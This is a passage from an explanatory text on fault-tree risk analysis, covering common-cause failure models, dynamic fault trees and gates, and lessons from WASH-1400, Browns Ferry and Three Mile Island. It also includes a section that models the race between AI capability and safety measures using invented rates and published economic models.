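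A maintenance manager would use this measure to decide which component's reliability to improve first. Halving the signal's failure probability would cut the plant's risk by 10%, whereas halving one pump's would cut it by 40%. The measure is also useful after an accident. If the plant has lost cooling and nobody knows why, there is about an 80% chance that both pumps have failed, so a repair crew would do well to check them first.

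Risk achievement worth is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain to occur, divided by the top event's normal probability. If the signal fails, loss of cooling is certain, so the signal's risk achievement worth is 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000. If one pump fails, cooling is lost if either the other pump or the signal also fails. Those failures are independent, so the probability of losing cooling is about 0.0201, and the pump's risk achievement worth is about 40.

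Operators can use this figure to decide which components they must keep working and which they can take out of service for repairs. A high value can also be a reason to add a backup. Weglian notes that making a component more reliable does not reduce its risk achievement worth, because the measure is calculated as if the component had already failed. A second control signal would reduce it, and so would a way for staff to start the pumps by hand.

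Relying on only one of these measures is risky. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, another of the company's help pages, notes that if a tree consists of a single AND gate, every event gets the same value. The same can happen with the plant's pumps. Suppose the first pump failed 20% of the time and the second only 0.2%. If they failed independently, their cut set would still have probability 0.0004, and both would still have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.8. But losing the first would make the risk about four times as high, while losing the second would make it about 400 times as high, because the plant would then depend on the less reliable pump.

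An analyst without probabilities can still calculate the fraction of combinations of the other components' states in which a given component determines whether the system fails. Andrews and Lunt call this fraction structural importance. The two pumps can be in four combinations of working and failed, and the signal determines whether the system fails in three of them, so its structural importance is 3/4, compared with 1/4 for each pump. Sorting the cut sets by order also puts the signal first, although the pumps account for four-fifths of the risk.

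Order is therefore a good guide to risk only when the basic events are rare, similar in probability and independent. The events may not be rare in models of AI catastrophe that rely on experts' subjective probabilities, which can be large. Even in well-understood machines, failures may not be independent. Vesely and colleagues warn that dependence between failures can make a cut set of two or more events much more likely than the product of the events' probabilities suggests. Even an exact BDD calculation will miss this dependence if the analyst has left the shared cause out of the tree.

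## How one shared cause defeats several components

In the plant with two pumps, {P1, P2} has a probability of 0.0004 only if the pumps fail independently. If one technician fits the wrong seal to both pumps, both stop for the same reason, and we can't find how often that happens by multiplying 0.02 by 0.02. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

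The analyst can add the shared cause to the fault tree as a new basic event, C. P1 and P2 now cover only the failures that affect one pump, so the first pump stops if P1 or C occurs, and the second stops if P2 or C occurs. Multiplying out the AND gate gives

(P1 + C)·(P2 + C) = P1·P2 + C.

{P1, P2} is still a minimal cut set, but {C} is now one too, which makes C a single point of failure. If C has a probability of only about 0.0004, it adds as much risk as the pair.

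O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* analyses a larger example with two generators and three pumps, any one of which can supply enough water. The first generator powers the first pump, and the second powers the other two. If all failures are independent, there are four minimal cut sets and no single point of failure. But the generators share a room, a maintenance crew and an installation procedure. The first and second pumps share a room and a crew, and the first and third share an installation procedure. Adding one basic event for each of these three pairs raises the number of minimal cut sets to ten. One of the new sets is a single point of failure, the shared cause that stops both generators. It accounts for 72% of the system's failure probability, and that total probability is about three and a half times what independent failures alone would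 give.

### Which shared causes belong in the tree

Analysts can often identify a shared cause in advance and include it in the tree, as with the power supply E in the earlier version of the plant. They can do the same with a shared location. A fire in one room can disable several systems, as a cable fire did at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975.

Other links are much harder to foresee. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, repeat an example from a US guide in which a steam leak made a room humid and a pump failed because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly. If they had made the same mistake with the pump next to it, the leak could have stopped both. No analyst could list every such chain of events, so risk assessments use a statistical model to cover whatever dependence the tree leaves out.

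Engineers disagree about which shared-cause failures to include in a statistical model. Between 2006 and 2020, US nuclear plants recorded 21 common-cause failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a water intake, and about 64 independent failures from such stress. For a group of two components, Wishart and colleagues report that about 22% of failures from extreme stress involve both, compared with 2% of failures from all causes. They argue that these cases don't belong in the statistical model, because the debris that blocks the pumps may also force the reactor to shut down. A general failure rate that includes such cases overstates the risk of pump failure on ordinary days and understates it when debris arrives.

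### The beta-factor model

The simplest statistical model has one parameter, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared by the whole group. If a component fails with probability q, the shared cause has probability βq, and the component fails by itself with probability (1 − β)q. A group of n redundant components, any one of which is enough, then fails with probability

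P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Nuclear engineers call each redundant line of equipment a train. Suppose each train fails with probability q = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.05 of that probability comes from a shared cause that disables every train. The shared cause then has probability 0.0005, and each train fails by itself with probability 0.0095. Two trains therefore both fail with probability 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about 0.00059.

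| Number of trains | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

If the failures were independent, a third train would cut the probability of system failure by a factor of 100. With the shared cause, a third train cuts it by only 15%, and a fourth has almost no effect. Adding more trains can't bring the probability below βq, the probability that the shared cause disables them all. The same limit would apply to safeguards on an AI system if one weakness could defeat them all.

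A designer with two trains would do better to reduce β than to add a third train. Halving β to 0.025 lowers the failure probability to about 0.00035, well below what a third train achieves. Roughly, the shared cause contributes more to the failure probability of two trains than independent failures do whenever β is larger than q. Good equipment often has a q well below 1%, so even a small β can make the shared cause the main contributor.

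### The alpha-factor model

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause stops every component in the group. But the cause might stop only two out of three, which would still defeat a system that needs two to work. A single β can also fit many patterns of failure. For example, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) tests repair policies on 31 failure models that all have the same β for any pair of components. One remedy, used in *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is to adjust β with an extra factor that depends on how many components the system has and how many it needs.

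The alpha-factor model instead uses a separate parameter for each number of components that can fail together. In a group of m components, α_k is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k of them:

α_k = n_k ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of recorded events in which k components failed. To use these fractions in a fault tree, the analyst converts them into probabilities. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, give a formula for failure rates that also works for small probabilities. The probability that a particular set of k components fails together is

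Q_k = q × kα_k ÷ [C(m − 1, k − 1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m)].

The factor k appears because an event that stops k components counts as k component failures. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of size k that contain a given component, and dividing by it splits the probability equally among those sets.

Suppose a group of three trains has q = 0.01, α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. The formula gives a probability of 0.00056 that all three fail together, and 0.00028 for each of the three pairs. About 11% of each train's failures are shared with at least one other train, so a beta-factor model of the same group would use β = 0.11.

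| What the system needs | Failure probability, beta-factor model | Failure probability, alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three trains | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| Two of the three trains | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |

The beta-factor model nearly doubles the estimated risk for the first system because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three trains. It understates the risk for the second because the failure of any one of three pairs of trains can cause that system to fail, and the model merges these three possibilities into one event.

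### Where the numbers come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays for a database of common-cause failures. As an NRC guide to it explains, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the failure reports that plants file and code the relevant events. Failures of three or four components at once are so rare that many of the counts are zero. Analysts therefore start from a prior estimate and update it with the data. If t_k is the prior estimate of α_k, N is the number of failure events and s is the weight of the prior, measured in events, the new estimate is

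(n_k + s·t_k) ÷ (N + s).

Troffaes and colleagues show how much the choice of prior can matter, using a group of four components and 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed in the other. No event involved all four, so the raw estimate of α₄, the probability that a failure event involves all four components, is zero. A prior that puts α₄ at 0.005, with a weight of ten events, gives 0.001. A prior that treats one, two, three and four failures as equally likely, with a weight of four events, gives 0.025, which is 23 times higher. They call this variation "somewhat alarming" and propose using a range of priors, which gives a lower and an upper bound.

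For a group of two, β equals 2α₂ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂), so the average α₂ of about 0.02 that Wishart and colleagues cite corresponds to a β of about 4%. Engineers who lack failure data can estimate β using IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. They score a design on factors such as the separation between components and staff training, then convert the score into a β, usually between 0.5% and 10%. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers this procedure and an alternative, Humphreys' method.

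Components that share a design, a room, a maintenance crew or a procedure have a higher β, but some of these links raise it more than others. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give an α₂ of 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. It rises to 1.5% when the cause is a design error, 1.9% when it is human error and 3.5% when it is environmental. Their prior estimates also vary by component type. Those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher than the average for all components, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower.

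### What the models' users admit

Both models are usually applied as if any two components were equally likely to fail together. This assumption can be far off. In O'Connor and Mosleh's illustrative data, a shared cause stops the first and second pumps in 3.9% of failures, but the first and third in only 0.1%. Their version of the alpha-factor model gives each link a separate value. It still groups only components of the same type, so the analyst would have to add by hand any event that strikes different types, such as a fire in a room with a generator and a pump.

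The ratios also come mostly from other plants, because a single plant seldom has enough common-cause failures to calculate its own. The analyst therefore multiplies an industry-wide ratio by the plant's failure rate. Suppose the plant with q = 0.01 and β = 0.05 buys better equipment, which halves the independent failures but doesn't affect the shared cause. The true β rises to about 9.5%, because the rate of shared failures stays the same while the total falls. An analyst who kept the borrowed 5% would wrongly conclude that the shared failures had almost halved too.

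Data are also becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, of which only two were complete common-cause failures. The decline is presumably good for the plants, but it makes the estimates depend more heavily on the priors. Ma and colleagues say analysts may need a new method.

Splitting the data by cause makes the shortage worse. The NRC wanted a separate ratio for each cause so that if bad maintenance had caused one pump to fail, for example, it could judge how likely the same mistake was to have disabled the others. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of these cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the true value could plausibly be 20 times the middle estimate. For 5% of the estimates, the error factor is above 10,000. The causes are uncertain too, because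 the database allows only one per event. In one case, the record of a common-cause failure lists construction or installation as the cause, while the records of the two component failures that made it up list inadequate procedures.

### Software

A second copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in the program. Unlike two pumps of the same design, which wear out at different times, two copies of a program make the same error whenever they receive the same inputs. For a software fault, β is therefore close to 1 unless the copies receive different inputs.

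A software fault is also present from the day the system is installed, but does no harm until an unusual condition triggers it. Muhlheim and Wood (2016), in *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures*, point out that a safety function is lost only if the trigger coincides with an event in which the plant needs that function. Years of normal operation are therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. They report that the digital safety systems US plants had installed over the previous 20 years had generally operated safely, but that about 40% of operating plants had reported actual or potential common-cause failures in those systems.

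Computers can also give previously separate components a shared cause of failure. Ma and colleagues distinguish a fault that disables redundant copies of a program from the failure of one digital system that controls many pieces of equipment. They recommend including the second kind of failure in the tree, as one would the failure of a shared power supply, because a ratio based on past hardware failures does not describe it.

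There is no agreed way to estimate how often nuclear safety software will fail. The NRC has traditionally avoided the problem by having applicants assume that a software fault has disabled the protection system during an accident, then show that the plant could still cope. Applicants may make realistic assumptions about the rest of the plant. The NRC also wants the displays and manual controls for critical safety functions to be different from the computers that run the automatic controls.

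*Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (US Nuclear Energy Institute, 2021) proposes a related test. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers first look for unsafe commands that the software could give, then set the failure probability of the whole digital system to 1 and calculate how much the frequency of core damage rises. This increase determines how much protection the system needs. Like risk achievement worth, it does not depend on how reliable the system is.

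Bao and colleagues object that treating failure as certain hides the safety gained by replacing old analogue equipment, and can lead plants to pay for protection they don't need. They instead estimate the probability of each software failure and put it in the fault tree. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to do this, using attributes specific to software. In their case study, Bao and colleagues found that software common-cause failures were very unlikely. But the plants' records contain too few software failures to check such a figure, and Muhlheim and Wood warn that the large uncertainties would make it hard to base the rules on probabilities.

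### How far diversity helps

The usual defence against a shared cause is diversity, using components that differ in design, manufacturer or principle of operation. Separating components and giving them different maintenance crews also removes some of the links between them. In O'Connor and Mosleh's example, putting the two generators in separate rooms with separate crews would cut the probability of their shared failure from 0.00012 to about 0.00005, and the failure probability of the whole system by about 40%. The shared cause would still be a single point of failure, because the generators would have the same installation procedure.

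Diversity can protect against causes of failure that nobody has thought of, so Muhlheim and Wood consider it the main defence against them. But they doubt that the forms of diversity used in analogue systems, such as measuring different signals or using different sensors, are enough for digital ones. Two safety systems with different sensors may still share a database or a processor. Even two programs written by separate teams can fail together if both teams worked from the same mistaken specification.

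Diversity also has drawbacks. Muhlheim and Wood note that a second design makes the plant more complex and can increase the risk that a safety system activates when it shouldn't. Engineers have to keep the two designs different whenever they modify one, and the quality of each may suffer because the work is divided.

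## When the order of failures matters

An ordinary fault tree shows which failures together cause the top event, but not the order they must happen in. Suppose the plant runs on its first pump and keeps the second in reserve, and a switch starts the second pump when the first one stops. If the switch breaks while the first pump is still running, the plant will lose cooling as soon as that pump fails. If the pump fails first, the switch starts the second pump, and after that the switch can break without harm.

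If W is the failure of the switch, a tree built from AND and OR gates gives the minimal cut sets {P1, P2} and {W, P1}. The second set covers both orders of failure, although it is dangerous only when the switch fails first. Suppose the switch and the first pump fail independently, each at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, and nobody repairs them. Each then has a 9.5% chance of failing within a year, and the chance that both do is 0.91%. The switch fails first in half of those cases, so the dangerous order has a probability of about 0.45%. The error grows with the number of events. If four rare failures are fatal in just one order, an AND gate overstates the probability of the fatal sequence by a factor of about 24, the number of ways to arrange four events.

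Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, point out that when analysts cover such simplifications with cautious assumptions, which are meant to overstate the risk, nobody knows how cautious the result is, and in some cases it is not cautious at all.

### Gates that record order

*Dynamic fault trees* add gates that depend on the order of events. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) traces them to work by Dugan and colleagues in 1992. Three of the gates do most of the work:

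- The event above a **priority-AND gate** occurs only if all the events below it occur in order from left to right. With W on the left and P1 on the right, the gate covers the dangerous order and leaves out the harmless one.
- The event above a **spare gate** occurs when the main component and every spare available to it have failed. Each spare has a dormancy factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its normal failure rate that applies while it waits. A spare tyre in the boot wears more slowly than one on the road.
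- A **functional dependency gate** has a trigger that makes other events occur. If the plant's shared power supply fails, for example, both pumps stop.

The dormancy factor can matter as much as the order. If each pump fails at a rate of 0.1 a year when running and the switch always works, the chance of losing both within a year is 0.0091 with a dormancy factor of 1. With a factor of 0, which means the second pump cannot fail until it starts, the chance is 0.0047.

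A cut sequence is a minimal cut set whose events must occur in a stated order. The plant has three: ⟨W, P1⟩, ⟨P1, P2⟩ and ⟨P2, P1⟩. Since the pumps can fail in either order, the list can be shortened to {P1, P2} and {W, P1, with W before P1}. Ruijters and Stoelinga, who use the same example, describe a simple way to find cut sequences. The analyst replaces the dynamic gates with ordinary ones, finds the minimal cut sets as usual, and then adds back any order requirements. The unordered sets are useful too, because a designer who blocks every one of them also blocks every cut sequence.

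Priority-AND gates can make a system non-coherent, meaning that an extra or earlier failure can make it safer. If the first pump fails early, while the switch still works, the second pump takes over and a later switch failure does not matter. A less reliable first pump can therefore make the sequence ⟨W, P1⟩ less likely. Ruijters and Stoelinga say non-coherence often indicates a modelling mistake or a poor design.

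The meaning of these gates is also ambiguous in some cases. Suppose the switch fails, then the first pump fails, and staff repair the pump but it fails again. The informal definition of a priority-AND gate does not specify whether its event occurs a second time. If two components fail at the same moment and both need the same spare, programs may assign the spare differently and produce different results for the same tree. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* warns that dynamic fault trees come in dialects with subtle differences in meaning.

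### Solving the tree with a Markov chain

The usual way to calculate the probability of the top event is to turn the dynamic tree into a Markov chain, which lists the states the system can be in and the rate of each move between them. The rates must be constant, so in the model a pump that has run for ten years is as likely to fail in the next month as a new one.

Suppose all three components fail at 0.1 a year, and the second pump can fail while it waits. The chain needs four states, one of which is the loss of cooling. The other three are:

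| State | What can happen next | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| A: first pump running, backup available | The first pump fails and the second takes over (to C) | 0.1 |
| | The switch or the second pump fails (to B) | 0.2 |
| B: first pump running, no backup | The first pump fails and the plant loses cooling | 0.1 |
| C: second pump running | The second pump fails and the plant loses cooling | 0.1 |

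If A, B and C also stand for the probabilities of being in those states, and L for the probability that the plant has lost cooling, they change over time as follows:

A′ = −0.3A
B′ = 0.2A − 0.1B
C′ = 0.1A − 0.1C
L′ = 0.1B + 0.1C

The plant starts in state A, so A = 1 and the others are 0. Solving the equations gives L = 0.0132 after one year. The ordinary tree ignores order and gives 0.0173, which is 31% too high.

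Four states are enough here because many histories lead to the same situation. Once the switch has broken, for example, it makes no difference whether the second pump still works. A program that recorded every history separately would need 16 states for three events: one with no failures, three with one failure, six with two and six with all three. It would need 9.9 million for ten events, compared with 1,024 combinations if order is ignored, and over six billion billion for twenty. Programs reduce the number of states by ignoring failures that no longer matter and treating identical components alike, but a large tree can still have far too many.

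### Separating the static and dynamic parts

Order usually matters in only a few parts of a system, so most of the tree doesn't need a Markov chain. Suppose the plant also loses cooling if its power supply fails. The pumps and the switch form a module, a part of the tree that shares no events with the rest. An analyst can use the four-state chain to solve the module, then replace the module with a single basic event of probability 0.0132. The result is an ordinary fault tree, which the analyst can solve with a binary decision diagram.

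Basgöze and colleagues automated this approach and tested it on 124 dynamic trees. Their program solved nearly all of them in under a second and was often thousands of times faster than building one Markov chain for the whole tree. Some of the trees were large and static except for a small dynamic part deep inside. The program solved these within a tenth of a second, while an older method that could only split a tree near the top took up to 100 seconds. Splitting helps much less if the dynamic part is large or if its events also appear elsewhere in the tree.

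Tolo and Andrews propose a method for handling dependent events that are scattered around the tree, without dynamic gates. In one of their examples, three components share a load, and one takes on the whole load if either of the others is out of service, which makes it more likely to fail. The analyst models only these three components, using a Markov chain or a similar tool, and calculates a probability for each of the eight combinations of working and failed. The binary decision diagram then uses these joint probabilities instead of multiplying three separate ones. The analyst still has to notice that the components depend on each other.

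Constant rates are another limitation, because some events follow a schedule. *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) analyses a power system with a backup battery that staff replace periodically. If the grid fails during a replacement, two diesel generators start, and the system fails if both break down before the grid or the battery is back. The analysis combines exact calculation with simulation because the exact calculation became far too slow beyond about twelve steps.

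Sometimes the length of the delay between failures matters as well as their order. Bozzano describes timed failure propagation graphs, in which each link from one failure to the next has a minimum and maximum delay. Engineers have used them to study whether the Solar Orbiter spacecraft's on-board systems can detect a fault and respond before it spreads.

### A race between capability and safety

Order is also central to one argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, write that the risk "has the dynamics of a race". In their view, there will be a catastrophe unless society develops safety measures before it develops ASI. They conclude that estimating the risk requires the probability of each development at different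 times.

Their own fault tree doesn't include this race. It combines conditions such as "an ASI is built" and "its actions are unsafe" with ordinary gates, which don't represent the order in which the conditions occur. They also sketch an event tree with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough in ASI might occur, but no matching tree for safety. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an earlier model, ASI-PATH, which includes time only in the names of events, such as "failure before takeoff".

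An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a dangerous system arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year and adequate safety measures at 0.05 a year, independently of each other. The average waits are then 10 and 20 years. An analyst who wants the risk over 20 years might join two basic events with an AND gate:

- the system arrives within 20 years: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 20) ≈ 0.86
- safety is still absent at year 20: e^(−0.05 × 20) ≈ 0.37

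Multiplying them gives 0.32. But this leaves out every case in which the system arrives in, say, year 6 and safety in year 15. Safety exists by year 20 in those cases, but it came too late. To include them, the analyst has to check whether safety is absent at the moment the system arrives, and add up the results over all possible moments:

∫₀²⁰ 0.1e^(−0.1t) × e^(−0.05t) dt = (0.1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 × 20)) ≈ 0.63.

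The chance that the system arrives first is therefore about twice what the simple multiplication suggests. There are five possible outcomes after 20 years:

| Outcome by year 20 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the system has arrived | 0.32 |
| Both have arrived, the system first | 0.32 |
| Both have arrived, safety first | 0.23 |
| Only safety has arrived | 0.09 |
| Neither has arrived | 0.05 |

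The simple multiplication counts only the first row. It also gives a probability that falls from 0.38 over 10 years to 0.08 over 50 years, although a longer period cannot make it less likely that the system has arrived first. The correct figures are 0.52 over 10 years and 0.67 over 50.

Ignoring order overstated the danger from the pumps, but it understates the danger in this race. A broken switch stays broken, so checking at the end of the year finds every dangerous case along with some harmless ones. In the race, missing safety measures can be added later, so a check at year 20 misses the cases in which they were added too late.

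The right choice is a priority-OR gate, whose event occurs if the leftmost input occurs before the others, whether or not they ever follow. It covers the first two rows of the table and gives 0.63. The more common priority-AND gate would count only the second row, because it requires both events to occur.

### What constant rates and independence leave out

Few models of AI risk explicitly represent the order of failures, and none seem to use dynamic fault trees. The closest models come mostly from economics and describe how capability and safety change over time.

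A constant rate treats each arrival as a single chance event that is equally likely in any year until it happens. Progress may be more gradual. Suppose the system and the safety measures each need four breakthroughs in a row, with average waits still at 10 years for the system and 20 for the safety measures. Over unlimited time, the chance that the system comes first rises from 0.67 to 0.83, because random variation partly averages out over four steps and the slower process is less likely to finish first.

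The danger may also change with capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The rate of catastrophe at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability, F′ is how fast it is rising and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which continues for as long as it is used. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger system. Safety knowledge reduces both, and in Gan's main scenario a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

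At full speed, λ rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Early safety research is valuable in this scenario because it reduces the danger from every later system, while a late pause cannot undo risks already taken. But the scenario rests on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut this chance to 40%, which means the model is not evidence that such a pause would work that well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same kind of model and notes that a pause stops the danger from new advances but not from systems already in use.

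The race also treats safety as either adequate or absent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, assumes that it improves gradually. He puts the risk from an ASI created in 2022 at 50% and guesses that each further year of research would lower it by about one percentage point, though he calls both figures very uncertain. With his figures and the invented arrival rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is about 0.37, compared with 0.63 in the all-or-nothing race.

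Independence is harder to defend than constant rates, because the people building the system can respond to the state of safety research. If they always waited for adequate safety measures, the system would never come before them. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competition could prevent them from waiting. In his model, two rivals choose when to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI deployed after τ years of safety research has a probability of 1 − e^(−λτ) of being aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. This is the same probability as if safety arrived at a constant rate λ.

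A catastrophe would cost both rivals the same amount, whichever of them caused it. When each compares deploying first with letting the other do so, that cost appears on both sides and cancels out. Each deploys once the prize is worth more than

I ÷ [(1 − 2s)π],

where I is the cost of deploying, s is the share of the prize that goes to the second rival, and π is the chance that the AGI is aligned. The size of the catastrophe does not appear in the formula. Better safety raises π and lowers the threshold, so progress on safety can bring deployment forward. The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one rival waits, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. If waiting made a catastrophe less likely, its cost would no longer cancel.

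Safety may depend on capability too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that decisive evidence about how hard such systems are to control cannot exist until sufficiently capable ones do. If nobody could finish the safety measures before then, the system would always come first, and the figure of 0.63 would rise to 0.86, the chance that the system arrives within 20 years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) allows for a weaker version of this link by letting the productivity of safety research change as AI becomes more capable.

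Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Under that strategy, safety has to arrive before full deployment, but not necessarily before the system exists. In the invented race, a two-year pause before deployment would lower the chance, over unlimited time, that safety comes too late from 0.67 to 0.60. If having the system to study tripled the rate of safety progress during the pause, the chance would fall to 0.49. Both reductions assume that the system does no harm during the pause.

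## Combinations that past risk assessments missed

A minimal cut set missing from the model adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is, and calculating more precisely will not reveal the omission. Accidents sometimes show that the analyst left out an event, treated linked failures as independent, or included the right combination with the wrong probability.

### The Reactor Safety Study

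When the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) began, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, assumed that a reactor had about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year (Wellock, 2021, *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study*). Norman Rasmussen, the nuclear engineer they hired to lead the study, gave them a rough early estimate that agreed. But after doing the detailed work, his team put the chance at one in 17,000 in its August 1974 draft.

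The final version of WASH-1400, published in October 1975, estimated 5 × 10⁻⁵ meltdowns per reactor-year, or one per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The team had modelled two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), a typical fault tree for one accident sequence had several thousand components and several thousand gates. The team used the minimal cut sets to pick out the combinations of failures that mattered most.

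Those combinations were a surprise because regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes. A small leak can be harder to deal with than a large one. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC, that a large leak lowers the pressure in the reactor, so low-pressure pumps can refill it quickly. After a small leak the pressure stays high, and the operators need pumps that can work against it.

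### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final version, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The draught pulled the flame into a foam seal, which caught fire. *A Short History of Fire Safety Research*, by Woods, Salley and Nowlen, reports that the fire burned for almost eight hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and many of those of a second. Operators had to improvise untested procedures to keep the first reactor's core cool. Candles had started fires at the plant before, but each time workers had beaten them out with a flashlight.

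The draft study gave no probability for a fire like this. Rasmussen's team had considered large cable fires, but judged that they would rarely start, that firefighters would contain them, and that the separation between cables would protect the safety systems.

After the fire, the team worked out what else would have had to go wrong for the core to melt. The most dangerous period began about five and a half hours into the fire, when the operators lost control of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. For about four hours they might have had to add water at high pressure, and the one suitable pump still running could not have supplied enough alone. The team estimated that fires like this one added about 20% to the meltdown risk from all other causes. Because that was within the study's margin of error, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the overall result was still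 valid, but it warned that the analysis followed the course of one fire.

The main fault was a missed dependence between pumps and valves that looked separate in the trees but had cables running through the same space. The core survived, so the fire was not a single point of failure, but it greatly reduced the number of further failures needed for a meltdown. The 20% figure may also have been too low for many plants. Woods and colleagues report that many later assessments either attributed over a fifth of a plant's total risk to fire or put the frequency of core damage from fire at 10⁻⁴ a year or more, which is at least twice WASH-1400's estimate for all causes.

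### Three Mile Island

A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC in 1978. The panel praised the use of fault trees but found that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainties and not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps delivered no water because their valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of it melted.

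WASH-1400 correctly identified small leaks as a likely start to a meltdown and predicted that the containment building would hold in most of the radioactive material. But as Bartel points out, its model of Surry contained no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they misread a meter. Surry and Three Mile Island also had different steam generators, so their accident sequences are not directly comparable.

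The missing event was therefore a human action, turning off the pumps. The stuck valve and the misleading panel made the operators more likely to do this, and that dependence was missed too.

### Counting near misses

The Lewis panel had recommended that the NRC learn more from what was going wrong at working plants. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) followed this advice in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They looked for precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

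They screened about 19,400 reports from US plants for 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 of them in detail and identified 169 precursors. They estimated the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too for each precursor. For example, if the plant with two pumps needed cooling while the first pump was broken, that would be a precursor with a probability of about 0.02, since the plant would then depend on the second pump. Fifty-two of the precursors had a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more.

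Combining these probabilities over 432 reactor-years of operation gave a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ severe core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's figure for meltdowns, though the comparison is rough because a core can suffer severe damage without melting down.

The Three Mile Island accident accounts for about half the estimate. Minarick and Kukielka gave it a probability of 1 because it had damaged the reactor's core. In a preface to their study, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

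The company that employed Minarick and Kukielka then asked another group of its staff for a critique. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, accepted the method for ranking precursors but argued that the overall figure indicated only past performance. Three Mile Island gives one accident in 432 reactor-years, or 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, and a single accident is weak evidence about an underlying rate. The plants had also changed in response to many of the events. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, an NRC memo sent with the study's summary, estimated that modifications required after four of the incidents should deal with about 85% of the risk.

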